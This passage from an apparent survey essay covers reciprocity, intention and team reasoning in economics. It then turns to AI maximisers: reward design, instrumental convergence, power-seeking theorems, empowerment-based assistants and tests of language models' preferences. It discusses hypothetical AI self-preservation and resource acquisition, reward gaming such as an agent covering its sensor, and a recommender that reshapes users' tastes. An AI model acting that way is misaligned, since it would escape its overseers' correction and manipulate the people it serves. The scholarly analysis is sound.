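Rabin's theory also predicts that you will defect against someone who has no choice but to cooperate, because forced cooperation isn't kind. Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith tested a similar case in a trust game. About two-thirds of second players returned a favour that the first player had chosen to do, and about one-third did so when the first player had no choice. The theory correctly predicts that fewer players would return a forced favour, but it also predicts that none would. It implies, too, that no one gives money to a passive stranger, although most of Andreoni and Miller's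 students did.

To model intentions, Rabin had to make payoffs depend on players' beliefs as well as their actions. Suppose Ann prefers the opera and Ben prefers boxing, but each would rather go out together than alone. Ben goes to the boxing. If Ann believes he expected her there, she has no grievance and will want to join him. If she believes he expected her to be at the opera, she will think he gave up a shared evening to spite her, and she may stay at the opera to spite him back. Her ranking depends on what she thinks Ben believed. Changing the numbers in an ordinary payoff table can't capture this, because the table gives Ann one number for each combination of places and so must rank joining Ben either above or below staying away.

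The drawback is that expectations can be self-fulfilling. In the small-stakes prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

### Reputation, inequality and hidden types

Some researchers think refusals are self-interested after all. In daily life people usually meet again, so they benefit from being known for refusing bad deals. They may bring the habit of refusing into the laboratory even when the experimenter tells them that the game is anonymous and will not be repeated.

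Güney and Newell tested this idea with 96 responders who knew that they would play the same partner again and that other players would learn of their decisions. When the proposer had passed over an equal split, 52% refused, no more than in the anonymous game. When the proposer had no choice, refusals rose from 14% in the anonymous game to 49%. People do care about their reputation, but they evidently had not been treating the anonymous game as a repeated one. If they had, about half would already have refused in that game when the proposer had no choice.

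Another explanation is that people dislike inequality, whatever caused it. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequality aversion in 1999. For two players, the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

where $x_i$ is her own money, $x_j$ is the other player's, $\alpha$ is how much she minds being behind and $\beta$ is how much she minds being ahead. A responder with two points against eight gets $2 - 6\alpha$ from accepting and 0 from refusing, so she refuses if $\alpha$ is above ⅓. This could explain why some people refused when the proposer had no choice. It can't explain the difference between 44% and 9%, because $\alpha$ doesn't depend on what the proposer might have offered.

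Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher also tried a game in which a refusal took two points from each player instead of leaving both with nothing. Refusing an 8–2 split then leads to 6–0, so the gap stays at six and someone who only dislikes inequality should accept. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 19% still refused, compared with 56% under the usual rule. The drop doesn't show that the other refusals came from a dislike of inequality, because revenge had also become less effective. By giving up two points, a responder could now take only two from the proposer instead of eight.

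The most successful reply is that responders use an offer to judge what kind of person made it. In a 1998 model by David Levine, people care more about the welfare of generous people than of spiteful ones, but can't see directly who is which. Let $w$ be the weight a responder puts on a point for the proposer. She refuses an 8–2 split if

$$2 + 8w < 0$$

which means that $w$ is below –¼. A proposer who passes over an equal split looks spiteful and lowers $w$, while one who could have kept everything looks fairly decent and raises it. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, has a related model, in which people get angry with anyone who shows less than a minimum of altruism. It can also account for the surprisingly large number of proposers who offer exactly half.

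Levine's responders react to the other person's character, while Rabin's react to what that person does. If a friend known to be kind made one mean offer, Rabin's responder would resent it, but Levine's, already sure of the friend's character, would not. Experiments with anonymous strangers can't easily separate the two theories, but they do rule out any model in which people care only about the final amounts, whether their own or everyone's.

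The evidence fits best with a mixture of motives. In Falk and Fischbacher's model (*A theory of reciprocity*, 2006), people react in full to an unequal split if the other player could have avoided it, and less strongly if he could not. The evidence that intentions matter is stronger for punishment than for reward. Several experiments found that people repaid a kindness about as generously when nobody had intended it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher suspected that the first players in some of these studies could only choose how kind to be, so their choices were too weak a signal of their intentions.

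Gintis (2005), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory*, argues that results like these do not undermine the view of people as maximisers. That is right if an economist counts "8–2 when 5–5 was possible" and "8–2 when nothing else was possible" as different outcomes. The economist then needs a theory of motives, such as Rabin's or Levine's, to use behaviour in one game to predict behaviour in another.

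### Intention in the law

Criminal law also grades the same harm by intention. Under the Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drew up in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, a driver who kills a pedestrian on purpose commits murder. One who consciously takes a serious and unjustified risk of killing someone commits manslaughter, and one who fails to notice such a risk when they should have commits negligent homicide. A careful driver who kills someone by accident commits no crime.

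Levine's model suggests that one reason for these distinctions is that a deliberate killer is more dangerous in future. But the code also distinguishes between two people who both know that their action will kill, one acting purposely and the other only knowingly, though it treats both as murder. The American philosopher Michael Bratman explored this distinction in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) with a case about two pilots. The first plans to bomb a school, so that the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy's people. The second plans to bomb a munitions factory next to the school. He wants only to destroy the factory, but he knows that the children will die too.

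Suppose both pilots learn that a planned troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The first pilot has to oppose it, because his plan depends on the children being there, while the second can support it. An economist could trace this difference to the pilots' beliefs about what will end the war, but Bratman was interested in what happens once each has formed his intention. The first has to find out when the school is full and reject anything that would empty it, while the second doesn't have to do either.

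### Why people stick to plans

Bratman concluded that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires, not just a combination of them. Someone can want to spend Saturday in Paris and also want to spend it in Rome, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to go to Paris, she stops comparing the cities and starts looking at trains.

In one of his examples, a person likes two bookshops equally and could visit either on the way home. Her ranking gives her no reason to choose one over the other. She picks one anyway, takes the road that leads to it and perhaps arranges to meet a friend nearby. Even before she makes that arrangement, she normally treats the choice as settled, although the other shop is still just as good.

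An economist can reply that planning saves effort, so a maximiser with limited time would also plan. Bratman largely agreed that planning is worthwhile for this reason, and also because it helps people coordinate with others and with their own later selves. But the benefit comes from a general habit of not reopening questions, and a person who checked each time whether keeping to her plan was best would lose much of it. Bratman also denied that merely forming an intention creates a new reason to act, since otherwise people could justify a foolish choice just by deciding on it.

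The philosopher Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle shows how hard it can be for a maximiser to form a plan. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin. By the afternoon, drinking can only make you worse off, so a maximiser who looks only at future outcomes won't drink. She knows this tonight, so she can't form the intention and doesn't get the money.

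Someone who could bind herself to a plan to drink the toxin would gain $1 million for a day's illness. The same ability would have protected the academic whose dean charged her $20 to keep a professorship she already had. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to carry out such a plan. David Gauthier argued that it can be, if adopting and carrying out the plan leaves the person better off than never adopting it. Bratman thought it irrational to drink the toxin, because the drinker would gain nothing by it and would later regret it. He saw more reason to keep a resolution against a third glass of wine, since the person would later be glad she had kept it.

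### What should we do?

In another puzzle, which game theorists call Hi-Lo, two people each write down "high" or "low" without communicating. If both write "high", they get £10 each. If both write "low", they get £1 each, and if their answers differ, they get nothing. "High" seems the obvious answer, but individual maximising doesn't single it out.

Let $p$ be the probability that the other player writes "high". Writing "high" is then worth $10p$ pounds on average and writing "low" is worth $1 - p$, so "high" is better if $p$ is above 1/11. To work out $p$, each player has to consider what the other expects her to do, which depends on what the other thinks she expects, and so on without end. If each expected the other to write "low", each would do best to write "low".

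Making the players kinder doesn't solve the puzzle, because if each wants the largest total for the two of them, the payoffs simply become £20, £2 and nothing. So the model is missing something that an economist cannot supply by adding more values to the utility function.

Two British economists, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, proposed that people often reason as members of a team. Each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" She ranks the four possible pairs of answers, sees that both writing "high" is best for the two of them, and writes "high". This reasoning takes one step and needs no estimate of $p$, as long as she is confident that the other player is reasoning in the same way.

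Defenders of individual reasoning have tried to reach the same answer. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten suggested in 1988 that rational players should choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone. This gives the right result, but the principle doesn't follow from individual maximising and has to be added to it. Another approach starts from a player who expects the other to choose at random. For her, "high" is worth £5 on average and "low" only 50p, so she writes "high", and so does anyone who expects to face a player like her. But each player then has to assume that the other has thought about the game less carefully than she has.

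In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested team reasoning against this step-by-step account in two experiments with coordination games. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the step-by-step account. The researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the setting, so an economist who wants to predict what two people will do may first have to find out whether they think of themselves as a team.

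## Artificial agents designed as maximisers

Economists may have to find out how people reason in order to predict what they will do, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) can choose how a machine reasons. They have often used *homo economicus* as the model. *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes the field's aim as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, called *machina economicus*. Such an agent takes in information, estimates the likely results of each available action, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

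Parkes and Wellman argued that economic theories of rule design may suit artificial agents better than they suit people. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes mentioned the revelation principle. Roughly, any result that a designer can get from strategic agents can also be reached with rules under which each agent does best by reporting its preferences truthfully. In one such auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 can't gain by bidding £120, because the higher bid changes the result only if the top rival bid is between £100 and £120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. People often overbid in laboratory versions of this auction, but a programmer can make software always bid its owner's true value.

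This argument is convincing for programs that calculate the best bid in a simple auction. In harder problems, machines run out of time just as Simon's chess player does. The argument is also weaker for language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing and may pick up human habits from it.

Economists leave people's ends unspecified, but the designer of a machine that maximises has to specify what it should maximise.

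### Reward as a single score

In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies what the system should maximise through a reward, a number the system receives after each step. Training adjusts the system to increase its total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising such a total can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

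Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what must hold for this to be true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth one about time. They proved that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if its utility has the form

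$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The fifth axiom means that putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(t)$. The step can shrink a preference to nothing but can't reverse it.

Some ordinary goals break this axiom. Suppose a robot with no memory and no way to tell whether soil is wet should water a plant exactly once. Watering is better than waiting at first, but waiting is better once the robot has watered the plant. Because the first step reverses the preference, no reward based only on the latest step will work. If watering earns a positive reward, the robot floods the plant, and if it earns a negative one, the robot lets the plant die. A moisture sensor solves the problem, because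 watering wet soil and watering dry soil then count as different steps and can earn different rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them.

A sensor doesn't help with goals that break the other axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as it can while keeping the chance of a breakdown to 10% or less. The fast route earns £20 with a 20% chance of a breakdown, and the slow route earns £10 with none. The firm prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds its limit. But tossing a coin between them earns £15 on average with a 10% chance of a breakdown, so the firm likes the coin toss best. No single score can express this preference, because the coin toss would have to score halfway between the two routes, not above both.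 Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such goals can violate independence.

The completeness axiom rules out goals that an agent cannot compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who gives a machine a single score for justice and mercy has therefore decided how much mercy a given amount of justice is worth, even if she has no view on the matter.

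A coherent score may also fail to measure what the designers want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. This maximised the score, but the researchers had wanted the agent to water the tomatoes.

### Goals that almost any machine would share

Suppose nobody knows what final goal an advanced machine has. Two writers argued that its behaviour would still be partly predictable, for the same reason that economists can predict that people want money. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described what he called basic AI drives, tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis: some means would help with such a wide range of final goals that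 many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He gave five examples:

- Staying in operation, since an agent that no longer exists can rarely do anything for its goal.
- Keeping its present goals, since an agent with different goals would stop working towards these ones.
- Becoming more intelligent and better informed.
- Developing better technology.
- Acquiring resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

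Bostrom combined this with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to calculate the digits of π. It would have no ill will towards people, but more computers would let it calculate more digits, and people might switch it off or be using materials it needs. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to check that there really were 32, unless it had something better to do or checking had a downside.

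Bostrom also described many exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve a particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, as someone facing Kavka's toxin puzzle would like to do. It might have no reason to become more intelligent if thinking takes too many resources. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its brain.

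Several philosophers reject the thesis's inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful for the agent's goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help with his own aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. The economist's budget argument has the same limit, since it doesn't show that everyone will work overtime for extra money.

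### One outcome or a choice of three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea into a theorem. For example, an agent might be able to press a button, which leads to outcome A, or open a door and then choose B, C or D. It stays permanently in whichever outcome it reaches. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so opening the door is the best action three times in four.

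The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 9 goes to A in six of these and to an outcome behind the door in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, then whatever rewards we start with, at least as many of the reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

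Unlike in the budget argument, the larger set here does not contain everything in the smaller one. A is not behind the door, so an agent that wants A should press the button. The theorem therefore applies to most reward functions, not all.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as roughly the reward it could get from there by acting perfectly, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that can only reach A gets ½ on average. An agent that can choose between B, C and D gets ¾, so it has more power.

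Now let A stand for being switched off. An agent that is off stays off, while one that keeps running can usually reach many other outcomes. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, who could otherwise have reached thousands of other outcomes. For most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better to avoid the ghost, even though most of these rewards look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They noted that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that trained systems rarely behave optimally.

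### Does it matter how we count the outcomes?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the switched-off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, each involving a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, there are three outcomes behind the door, and rewards are independent, Dreamland is the best choice 100 times in 103. Designers could then keep most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

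An obvious reply is that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad accepts this but points out that it undermines the original argument too. If we can't count 100 kinds of sheep-counting as 100 chances of a high reward, we need a reason to count B, C and D as three. When the agent's goal gives all three the same reward, there are only two independent draws, and opening the door is best only half the time.

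A defender of the theorem can answer that real goals distinguish between many of the things a running machine could do, but between few of the ways it could be off. That is probably true of most goals people would give a machine. But it is an assumption about goals, like the economist's assumption of non-satiation, and the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about goals.

### What follows from random goals

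Gallow and Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, both ask what we could predict about a rational agent if its goals really were random. Gallow begins with a single decision and proves that, for any two actions, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. With three or more actions, there is a bias towards those that leave less to chance. If the strengths of an agent's desires for different outcomes follow the same bell curve independently, the spread of an action's possible expected utilities is proportional to

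$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k p_k^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an even chance of two. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best of all, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of choosing three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias doesn't clearly favour survival or self-improvement, because an agent that stays around or becomes cleverer may make the future harder to predict.

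Gallow's first result is compatible with the theorem of Turner and colleagues. In the example with the door, A beats each of B, C and D half the time, but going through the door is still the best choice three times in four because it leads to all three, any of which might be the best outcome. So the advantage of having options appears when an agent makes one choice now and another later. In such sequences, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, and another towards keeping one's present desires. When a commenter argued that most random agents would gain control early and use it later, Gallow was not at all confident about what such agents would do.

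He also denies that keeping options open is the same as seizing power. Thorstad reports that Gallow thinks disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the bias towards keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every gamble that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will almost certainly choose it.

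But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each. The table shows the best expected utility that two agents can get:

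| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither position gives more power in general. Macaulay's objection about the army and the fleet makes the same point, and it applies equally to machines.

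Tarsney thinks the objection matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would find such power attractive, whatever its goals, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much to get it. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

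### Would training give a machine random goals?

Thorstad objects that nobody builds a machine by choosing its goals at random. He uses his own values as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at –100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more swaps that favour crime. But he was never likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing was never likely to swap the numbers. Similarly, he argues, training on reasonably good data makes some goals much more likely than others, so we can learn little about how a trained system will behave by counting possible goals.

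Given this objection, the theorem's three-in-four figure can't be read as the probability that a real system will seek power. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They accepted that designers try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be anything like random.

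One reply is that training leaves room for error, because many goals fit the same behaviour, just as many utility functions fit the same purchases. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

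That is good evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when the bad plan is the easiest way to finish. A model could give the right answer in a test without having what Sen calls commitment.

Another reply is that the argument does not depend on goals being random. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that agents that plan strategically will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. A system that learns to maximise a company's profits has an ordinary goal, and capital and continued operation would both help it achieve that goal. An analyst can start from such a system's actual goal and work out what would serve it, as economists usually do.

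Thorstad replies that an agent can want something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money is useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity has to show that agents would want power enough to override everything else they value. None of the theorems shows this, because they don't cover what else an agent values. But a pure profit maximiser values nothing else, so Thorstad's reply depends on designers managing to give machines other values too. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

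These arguments give developers good reason to check whether a system seeks power, particularly if it plans far ahead. They don't provide an estimate of how often a system will seek power. Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so is more than enough to worry about.

### Assistants that increase people's options

Some researchers have put the idea of a general-purpose means to constructive use. An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants could try to give the user more control, since control is useful for most purposes. They measure control by empowerment, which in its standard form is

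$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the person's present situation, $A$ is the action they take and $S'$ is the situation that results. $I$ is the mutual information between $A$ and $S'$, which is how much an observer who learns one would find out about the other, in bits. The maximum is over all the probabilities the person might assign to their actions. If each action reliably leads to one place, empowerment is $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of places within reach. Someone who can get to eight rooms has three bits of empowerment, and locking four of the doors reduces it to two. Someone in a broken lift that goes to a random floor whichever button they press has none, because their choice doesn't affect where they end up.

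In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used empowerment to build an assistant that doesn't have to guess a person's goal. Guessing is hard when there are many possible goals, and an assistant that guesses wrong may get in the way. Empowerment takes too long to compute in realistic settings, so they used a quicker substitute based on how widely a person's final positions vary when actions are random. They tested the assistant successfully with people remotely controlling a simulated vehicle. An obvious weakness of the substitute is that the broken lift would get a high score.

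*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes a measure called effective empowerment, which counts only the influence people have through the kinds of things they already do, so an assistant gets no credit for making useless places easier to reach. But the measure may undervalue options that people have never used because they were never available, such as going upstairs for someone who has never been able to climb stairs.

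*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Its training method, Empower, searches human-written code for the longest next passage to which another language model assigns a high enough probability. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The programmer therefore does less routine typing but still makes the decisions that could have gone several ways. Under certain assumptions, the method computes an approximate upper limit on the empowerment of a passage, so the programmer gives up little control by letting the assistant write it.

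However, predictable text can still be important. If most programmers leave a password unprotected, an assistant trained like this may complete the mistake for them. There are also more general problems with using empowerment as a goal:

- Handing car keys to a drunk friend gives him more places to go.
- If two people want to use the same narrow road, an assistant that keeps it clear for one takes options away from the other.
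- Some people want fewer options. Simmel's monks threw money away, and Gallow observes that a long menu takes effort to read and that having more choice than others can cause resentment.
- The score depends on how the designer divides up the world, as it did with Dreamland. An assistant could raise it by offering a hundred nearly identical shades of paint.

An assistant can avoid the first two problems only if it knows something about what its user values and what other people need. Increasing someone's options is therefore a reasonable default when their goals are unclear and mistakes are easy to undo, but it can't fully replace knowing their goals.

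### Preferences that change along the way

The more common approach is to learn what people prefer and have the machine satisfy those preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticises this as a theory of alignment, the project of making AI systems reliably act on human values. The theory holds that a machine should maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences, or of people's combined preferences if it serves many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences for reasons, out of values that a ranking doesn't fully describe, so a machine that has only the ranking lacks some of what matters. They propose holding AI systems to standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and having the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

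Hausman could reply that a preference in his sense already includes a person's values. That reply works for a single choice at one moment, but a machine given only the final ranking could not work out what to do when the options or the reasons changed, as when the hospital visitor finds her friend asleep.

A further problem arises when the machine can influence what people prefer. Suppose a music service earns a point whenever a listener gets the kind of song she wants. She wants obscure jazz, which the service can supply only three times in ten. If it plays her popular songs until she wants those instead, it can supply what she wants nine times in ten, which triples its score without serving her three times as well.

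*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that changes what they want. It also argues that preferences exist at several levels and over different lengths of time, and that it is unclear which level a machine should follow. For example, an assistant that ordered whatever Frankfurt's unwilling addict asked for would satisfy his craving but not his wish to be rid of it.

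Forbidding the service to influence its listener at all would be too strict. Callard's music student wants her tastes to change, and a good teacher helps her change them. The music service also changes a listener's taste, but the student chose the class for that purpose. To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs to know what the listener was trying to become, and her record of choices may not show it.

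## Whether language-model agents behave like economic man

Researchers who study language models also have mostly a record of choices to work from. Developers train a model to predict human writing and then train it further on ratings and rewards, without writing a utility function for it, so whatever preferences it has are a by-product of training. Researchers have mostly studied these preferences with experiments that economists designed for people.

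A language model could behave like economic man in three senses. Its choices might be consistent, so that some utility function fits them. It might seek money or power without being told to. Or it might pursue money with few scruples when told to. A model could fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the other two.

### Are a model's choices consistent?

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo repeatedly divided a budget between two options in four areas: investment risk, payments now or later, sharing with another person, and food. Its choices rarely violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out cycles of revealed preference, and were more consistent than those of people who faced the same decisions. But they became less consistent when the researchers stated the prices differently or offered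 a short list of options instead of letting it divide the budget freely.

In the same year the economist John Horton ran GPT-3 through several classic experiments and called the simulated participant *homo silicus*. In one experiment, the model chose how to divide money between two people. It picked the equal split when instructed to care only about fairness, and the split that paid it most when instructed to care only about itself. Each set of choices fitted a utility function, but which function depended on the instructions.

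Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that larger models have coherent preferences of their own. They asked models, including GPT-4o, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a long list, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their method, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the probability that a model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

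where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer cycles. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Critics replied that the method had produced some of these results. The models had to pick one of two outcomes. When Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference between lives in different countries, it mostly did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picks the first outcome scores 50%, the same as a model that is indifferent. These objections count against the exchange rate for lives more than against the general finding, since choosing by order would not produce a stable ranking of hundreds of outcomes.

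Broader tests have found a mixture of calculation and human-like bias. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave models questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields. They reported a high level of rationality overall, especially in larger models and in realistic rather than abstract settings. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but also some that were already old, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna.

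Bini and colleagues separated questions about beliefs, which have right answers, from questions about preferences, which don't. According to Klement, in *AI is only human*, the models nearly always answered the belief questions correctly, such as whether a coin that has landed heads five times is now more likely to land tails. On many preference questions, such as how bad it is to lose £100 compared with how good it is to gain it, GPT, Claude and Gemini showed the same biases as people. Klement explains the difference by saying that models are good at mathematics but can learn what to prefer only from human writing. Llama was an exception, as it tended to be more rational about preferences and more human about beliefs.

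### Contracts and portfolios

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, estimated utility functions from decisions with a cost attached. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve a programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Before deciding, it estimated its chance of success, $\hat p$. If declining has utility 0, a maximiser of expected utility accepts when

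$$\hat p\,u(1) + (1 - \hat p)\,u(-1) > 0$$

Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, while a model that correctly predicted which tasks it could do would have made 50 cents per contract.

Every model was overconfident, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 remained overconfident, but after a few failures it cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion. A model that weights a $1 loss four times as heavily as a $1 gain will accept only when it estimates its chance of success at above 80%, which can compensate for its overconfidence.

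This is a fairly easy test of rationality. The stakes were the same in every contract, so any model that accepts above some cut-off and declines below it will fit a utility function. A harder test would vary the prizes and check whether the same function still fits.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a more direct method. A language model gives every possible next word a score $s$ and, in the standard set-up, picks word $a$ with probability

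$$P(a) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_b e^{s_b}}$$

Economists have long used the same formula, with utilities in place of scores, to describe people whose choices are partly random. Buchanan and Foster could therefore read a model's preferences from its scores instead of inferring them from many choices. In a portfolio task, all twelve models they tested were risk-averse to different degrees and rejected options that were worse than another in every respect.

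Language models are often consistent while the wording of the prompt stays the same, but much less so when it changes. The formula requires that if a model picks fund A one and a half times as often as fund B, it should go on doing so when fund C is added to the list. The models tested violated this requirement, possibly because a new option adds words to the prompt, which can alter the scores of the old options too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that the results of revealed-preference tests in general depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

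### Do models seek money without being told to?

Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer in the ultimatum game, but language models often don't. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, summarise several studies in which models, like people, turned down low offers unless they were told to act as pure maximisers. The resemblance to people varied with the model and the prompt.

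In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people in a set of such games. Where the chatbots differed from the typical person, they were usually more generous and cooperative. They acted as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's, like Edgeworth's utilitarian ($\lambda = 1$) rather than his egoist. Zhou and colleagues also found models more cooperative than people, but their benchmark uses the word "rational" awkwardly. In a single public-goods game, where players can put tokens into a shared pool that benefits everyone, a model scores as more rational the more tokens it keeps, but in the benchmark's tests of groups, models score as more rational when they cooperate well.

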